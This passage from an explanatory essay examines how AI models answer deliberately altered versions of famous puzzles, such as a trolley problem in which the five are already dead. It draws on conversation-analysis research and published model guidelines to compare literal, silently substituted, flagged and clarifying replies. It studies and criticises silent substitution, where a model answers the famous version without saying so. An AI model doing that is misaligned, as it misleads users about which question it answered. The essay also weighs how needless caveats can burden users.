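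In half of the trials, the prompt would say that the wording is exact and contains no errors. This removes the main reason for reinterpreting the question, but it might also make the model read more carefully. A third group of prompts should therefore ask the model to read carefully without mentioning errors. If the statement about exact wording reduces answers to the famous version much more than the request to read carefully does, the model was probably correcting suspected errors in the other trials.

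Finally, the tester would ask the model to restate the question it had answered and mention anything it had set aside. This should come after the answer, since restating the question first might help the model notice the change. Scoring should also have a separate category for flagged answers, so that a model that gives both answers and explains why isn't marked wrong.

| Test | If models reinterpret | If models miss the change |
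|---|---|---|
| Likely slip compared with unlikely slip of the same size | More famous answers for the likely slip | Little difference |
| Misspellings elsewhere in the message | More famous answers | No more, and perhaps fewer |
| Well-known compared with obscure original | More famous answers, mostly for likely slips | More famous answers for both kinds of edit |
| Statement that the wording is exact | Famous answers nearly disappear | Many remain, about as many as after a request to read carefully |
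| Restatement after the answer | Mentions the changed detail and why the model set it aside | Gives the famous detail, or the changed one without explaining why the answer ignores it |

The restatement is the least reliable of these tests, because a model can reread the prompt and make up a reason after answering. If a model claims it suspected a slip but gives the famous answer as often for 18 as for 14, it probably didn't suspect one when it answered.

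The experiment should also record solutions like o1's, which used the altered number but followed the famous method. A model that often does this is processing the altered wording but failing to adapt its method to it. Telling it that the wording is exact would probably not help much, because it wasn't treating the alteration as a mistake.

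## What a cooperative reply does when the question is in doubt

Someone who can't be sure whether "dead" in the altered trolley problem was a slip still has to reply, and Grice's maxims apply to the reply as much as to the question.

A bare "No" could answer either version, so the asker can't tell which question the model answered. Several paragraphs weighing five lives against one would show an attentive reader that the model had answered the famous version, but not whether it had corrected "dead" on purpose or had never taken it into account.

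A substituted reply can violate the maxim of quality, which requires adequate evidence. "Pulling the lever would save five people" is true of the famous version but false of the scene the asker described, so a respondent who says it is guessing that the asker meant the famous version. A 9% chance of being right, the invented figure for "dead", is inadequate evidence. An 83% chance, the figure for a changed digit, is decent evidence, but the asker doesn't know that the answer depends on a guess. A conditional such as "If the five were alive, pulling the lever would save them" avoids this problem because it is true whatever the asker meant.

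Answering the famous version without saying so also strains the maxim of quantity, because the asker can't use an answer without knowing which question it addresses. It strains the maxim of manner too, as a trap question does, by leaving unclear what the respondent is contributing.

If the guess was right, the asker gets the answer they wanted and isn't misled about the dilemma. But they go on believing that they wrote what they meant. This hardly matters to someone who was idly curious, while a teacher checking a question before printing it for a class needed to hear about the slip more than they needed the answer.

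### How people deal with each other's mistakes

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) uses recordings of everyday talk to describe how people fix problems of speaking, hearing and understanding. Speakers correct themselves far more often than others correct them, partly because they get the first chance. Hearers rarely interrupt to point out a problem, and often wait briefly after the speaker finishes, which gives the speaker another chance. When hearers do step in, they usually just show where the problem is and let the speaker fix it, even if they know the correction.

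In one recording, a boy called Steven counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten" during a game of water tag. Susan asks, "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" Steven repeats the mistake. Nancy asks, "Eleven?" and he finally says "seven". Both girls evidently knew the right number, but neither told him.

Another speaker says the first time they were stopped from selling cigarettes was that morning. After a second's silence, someone asks, "From selling cigarettes?" and the speaker replies, "From buying cigarettes." This gives the charitable defence some support, since people evidently do say a word when they mean its opposite, though "dead" was added to the dilemma rather than swapped for another word. But the hearer asked about the odd word instead of silently replacing it.

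Schegloff and colleagues found that people in conversation usually leave the decision about a correction to the person who knows what they meant. Their findings don't show that correcting someone is rude, because they use "preference" as a technical term for how conversation is organised, not for what people want.

A chatbot can't copy the helpful pause, because the user has already finished and sent the message. The reply is the first place where the chatbot can raise the problem. Asking a question back also takes longer than in speech, where "Eleven?" takes less than a second, so the question should be precise. Schegloff and colleagues rank the ways of pointing to a problem by how well they locate it, from "Huh?" through a repetition of the puzzling words to "You mean" followed by a guess. People prefer the more precise ones and sometimes switch to them halfway. When one speaker plans to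 stay until Monday, another begins to repeat "til", breaks off, and asks whether that means "like a week from tomorrow". Likewise, "Do you mean that the five people are already dead?" is a better question than "Could you clarify?"

People also let mistakes go. When an Avon saleswoman muddles her grammar, her customer just says "Uh huh". Jefferson, in *Preliminary notes on abdicated other-correction*, describes hearers who could see that a statement is wrong but accept it anyway. The speaker then corrects it, and the hearer responds exactly as before, perhaps to play down the mistake. A hearer who says "uh huh" hasn't answered a different question and has left the speaker free to make the correction, which weakens any attempt to defend substitution as a similar kind of tact.

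### Corrections inside a reply

A better precedent for silent repair is what Jefferson (1987) calls embedded correction in *On exposed and embedded correction in conversation*. An exposed correction interrupts the conversation to deal with the mistake, whereas an embedded one uses the right word in an ordinary reply. The reply "Noah took two" to the Moses question contains an embedded correction, so it answers the question without lecturing the asker.

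Including the name "Noah" in the reply works because the asker can see it and adopt it, ignore it, or object that they really did mean Moses, whereas "Two" alone gives them nothing to object to. In one of Schegloff and colleagues' examples, a speaker asks which ones are closed and which are open, and the other person starts pointing. The first speaker says, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads." The pointing revealed which question the other person was answering, so the asker could correct the misunderstanding immediately.

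If a model replied to the altered trolley problem by discussing "five living people", it would come close to making an embedded correction. But an asker who meant "dead" would have to notice the change, perhaps somewhere in several paragraphs, and write again. If the model answered only "Yes", the asker would have no corrected word to notice.

### Four replies to the trolley problem

The difference between the possible replies is easier to see with examples.

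| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Literal | "No. The five are already dead, so you would kill someone and save nobody." |
| Substituted | "Yes. It is better to lose one life than five." |
| Flagged | "No, because the five are already dead. If you meant the usual version, in which they are alive, many people would pull the lever." |
| Question back | "Do you mean that the five people are already dead?" |

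The literal reply is useful even to someone who made a slip. The reason it gives repeats the decisive words, "already dead", so an asker who was picturing living people will probably notice them and realise what happened. They still have to write again, but they are unlikely to mistake the reply for an answer to the famous version.

The flagged reply saves them that extra message, and it can begin with the famous version. For the chameleon puzzle, where someone might easily type 15 for 13, a model could reply, "The answer is no if you meant 13 purple chameleons, but yes with the 15 you wrote."

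Asking users which version they meant delays the answer for everyone, including those who wrote exactly what they meant. Asking makes more sense when the answers to both versions would be long, or when the model is about to do something hard to undo.

### What a wrong guess costs

We can compare the replies by giving them costs. These numbers are invented, like the earlier probabilities. Suppose that silently answering the wrong question costs 10, and the extra length of a flagged answer costs 1. If p is the probability that the asker meant the famous version, the expected costs are:

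- literal answer: 10 × p
- substituted answer: 10 × (1 − p)
- flagged answer: 1

| Probability that the asker meant the famous version | Literal | Substituted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.9 | 9.1 | 1 |
| 83% | 8.3 | 1.7 | 1 |

The flagged answer has the lowest expected penalty whenever p is between 10% and 90%. At 9%, the literal answer wins by only 0.1, which is too little to mean much. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 12 instead of 10, the literal answer's expected penalty would be about 1.1, and it would lose. The flagged answer's penalty also stays at 1 whatever p is, which helps a respondent who has to guess p.

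However, the table is based on a literal answer that gives no reason, such as a bare "No". Suppose that giving the reason reduces the loss caused by a wrong guess from 10 to 3, because the asker notices the problem and only has to write again. If the chance of a wrong guess is 9%, the literal answer's expected loss is then about 0.3, well below that of the flagged answer. At 83% it is 2.5, so flagging is still better. For "dead", a plain answer with its reason is therefore probably enough.

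The same reduction should apply to an embedded correction, which is the best result for the charitable defence. At 83%, "With 13 purple chameleons, they can't" would carry a penalty of only about 0.5, if the asker could be relied on to notice the 13. But people overlook digits, and adding the three words "you wrote 15" would surely carry a much smaller penalty than the 1 allowed for a full flagged answer.

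### When the answer affects a patient

A wrong answer can do more harm when a clinician describes parents who have agreed to their child's transfusion. Suppose a wrong answer now carries a penalty of 1,000, while flagging the doubt still carries a penalty of 1. Even if there is only a 1% chance that the parents really refused, the expected penalty is 10 for the literal answer, 990 for advice based on a refusal, and 1 for the flagged answer. Flagging now has the lowest expected penalty whenever the probability of refusal is between 0.1% and 99.9%, so it can be worth mentioning a doubt here that would be too small to mention in a philosophy puzzle.

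Giving a reason is also less of a safeguard here than it was for the trolley, where a person who typed "dead" by accident knows that they were thinking of living people. A clinician who misread the notes believes that the parents agreed, so "because the parents have agreed" won't alert them. A useful flag would include a reminder to confirm that the consent is on record and advice on what to do if it isn't.

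High stakes also strengthen the case for asking first. Suppose that 1% of readers miss the flag and act on whichever answer comes first, and that the delay from asking counts as a loss of 2. For the trolley, missed flags add at most 0.05 to the expected loss from a flagged answer, so asking is never worth the delay. For the transfusion, a flagged answer has a higher expected loss than a question once the chance that its first answer is based on the wrong reading exceeds 10%. This assumes there is time to ask. If the child is losing blood, a delay could be far worse than that, and the reply should immediately say what to do in either case.

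### What developers ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and behaviour it wants from its models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask for requests to be "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so changing it would be too liberal. Answering a dilemma about five dead people as if they were alive looks more like an overly liberal reading, because it changes the content of the question.

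A defender could point out that Askell and colleagues also tell Claude to look for the "most plausible interpretation", which may be the famous version if the change is a single digit. But that instruction helps Claude decide which question to answer, not whether to tell the user which one it chose. They also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell Claude to ask in cases of "genuine ambiguity".

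Their advice on programming applies more closely to suspected mistakes. If Claude finds other bugs while fixing the one a user asked about, it should point them out but need not fix them. By analogy, a model that thinks "dead" is a mistake should say so and leave the word unchanged.

Another of their examples shows that charity can mean taking odd wording as intended. An airline that uses Claude for customer service might tell it not to discuss the weather, even if customers ask. The instruction looks strange, but a new employee would assume there was a reason for it, such as not wanting to seem to give authoritative advice about delays. Claude should give the airline the same benefit of the doubt. The example concerns instructions from businesses, which Claude generally trusts more than users, but the reasoning follows the relevance argument.

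OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand human intentions, which seems to support the charitable defence. However, a passage from the revised text, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises both purely literal models and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The passage is about people who might regret a request, such as one to send an angry email. It applies only by extension to altered riddles, where a model that silently replaces the question also privately decides what the user wants.

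The Spec's example about comparing job offers fits better. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model may rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. A flagged answer likewise shows the user what it assumes about the question and lets them correct it. The revised account of honesty also supports flagging. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it includes being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about".

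In another example, a user tells the model to order chicken pad thai, and an old order available to the model shows that the user has a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether to add a note about the allergy, and counts it as wrong either to ignore the allergy or to add the note without asking. OpenAI objects to adding the note without asking because that would pass on private health information, so the parallel with riddles is partial. But the example still illustrates when to ask first, because the model is about to place an order and not just give an answer.

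These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always do so. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the revised Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### Whether flagging becomes tiresome

A chatbot that queried every unusual phrase would be exhausting to use, and Askell and colleagues explicitly reject "hedge-everything" help. The invented penalties also favor answering ordinary messages literally. Suppose someone sends 1,000 of them, each with a 0.5% chance of containing a slip that would make the literal answer wrong. Answering them all literally would produce five wrong answers on average, for a total penalty of 50 at 10 each, while flagging them all would bring a penalty of 1,000 at 1 each.

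Unnecessary caveats can mislead people too. If a model answered the standard trolley problem with "assuming the five people are alive", the asker might reread their message to find what raised the doubt. Readers told that John paid the cashier start to wonder whether he usually pays, and a needless caveat invites the same sort of inference. People who see caveats on every answer will probably also stop reading them, including the one about the transfusion.

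The objection therefore rules out flagging everything, but it doesn't justify silent substitution. A model could decide what to flag by following the 2025 version of the Model Spec, which told models to consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" (OpenAI, 2025). If the famous and altered versions have the same answer for the same reason, a model has nothing to flag. It can silently correct "surgoen" and answer the Moses question with "Noah took two". It needs to say more only if the two readings lead to different answers and the less likely one is still a serious possibility, or if a mistake would do real harm.

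Flagging can also be brief. In 2026, a user gave a chatbot a version of the surgeon riddle in which the boy's mother was driving and is now in the waiting room. The model replied that the doctor is the boy's father. It then explained that this version swaps the parents, which leaves no puzzle to solve, and mentioned that the doctor could instead be a second mother. The answer was in the first sentence, so a reader who didn't want the explanation could have stopped there. A single reply doesn't show how often models do this.
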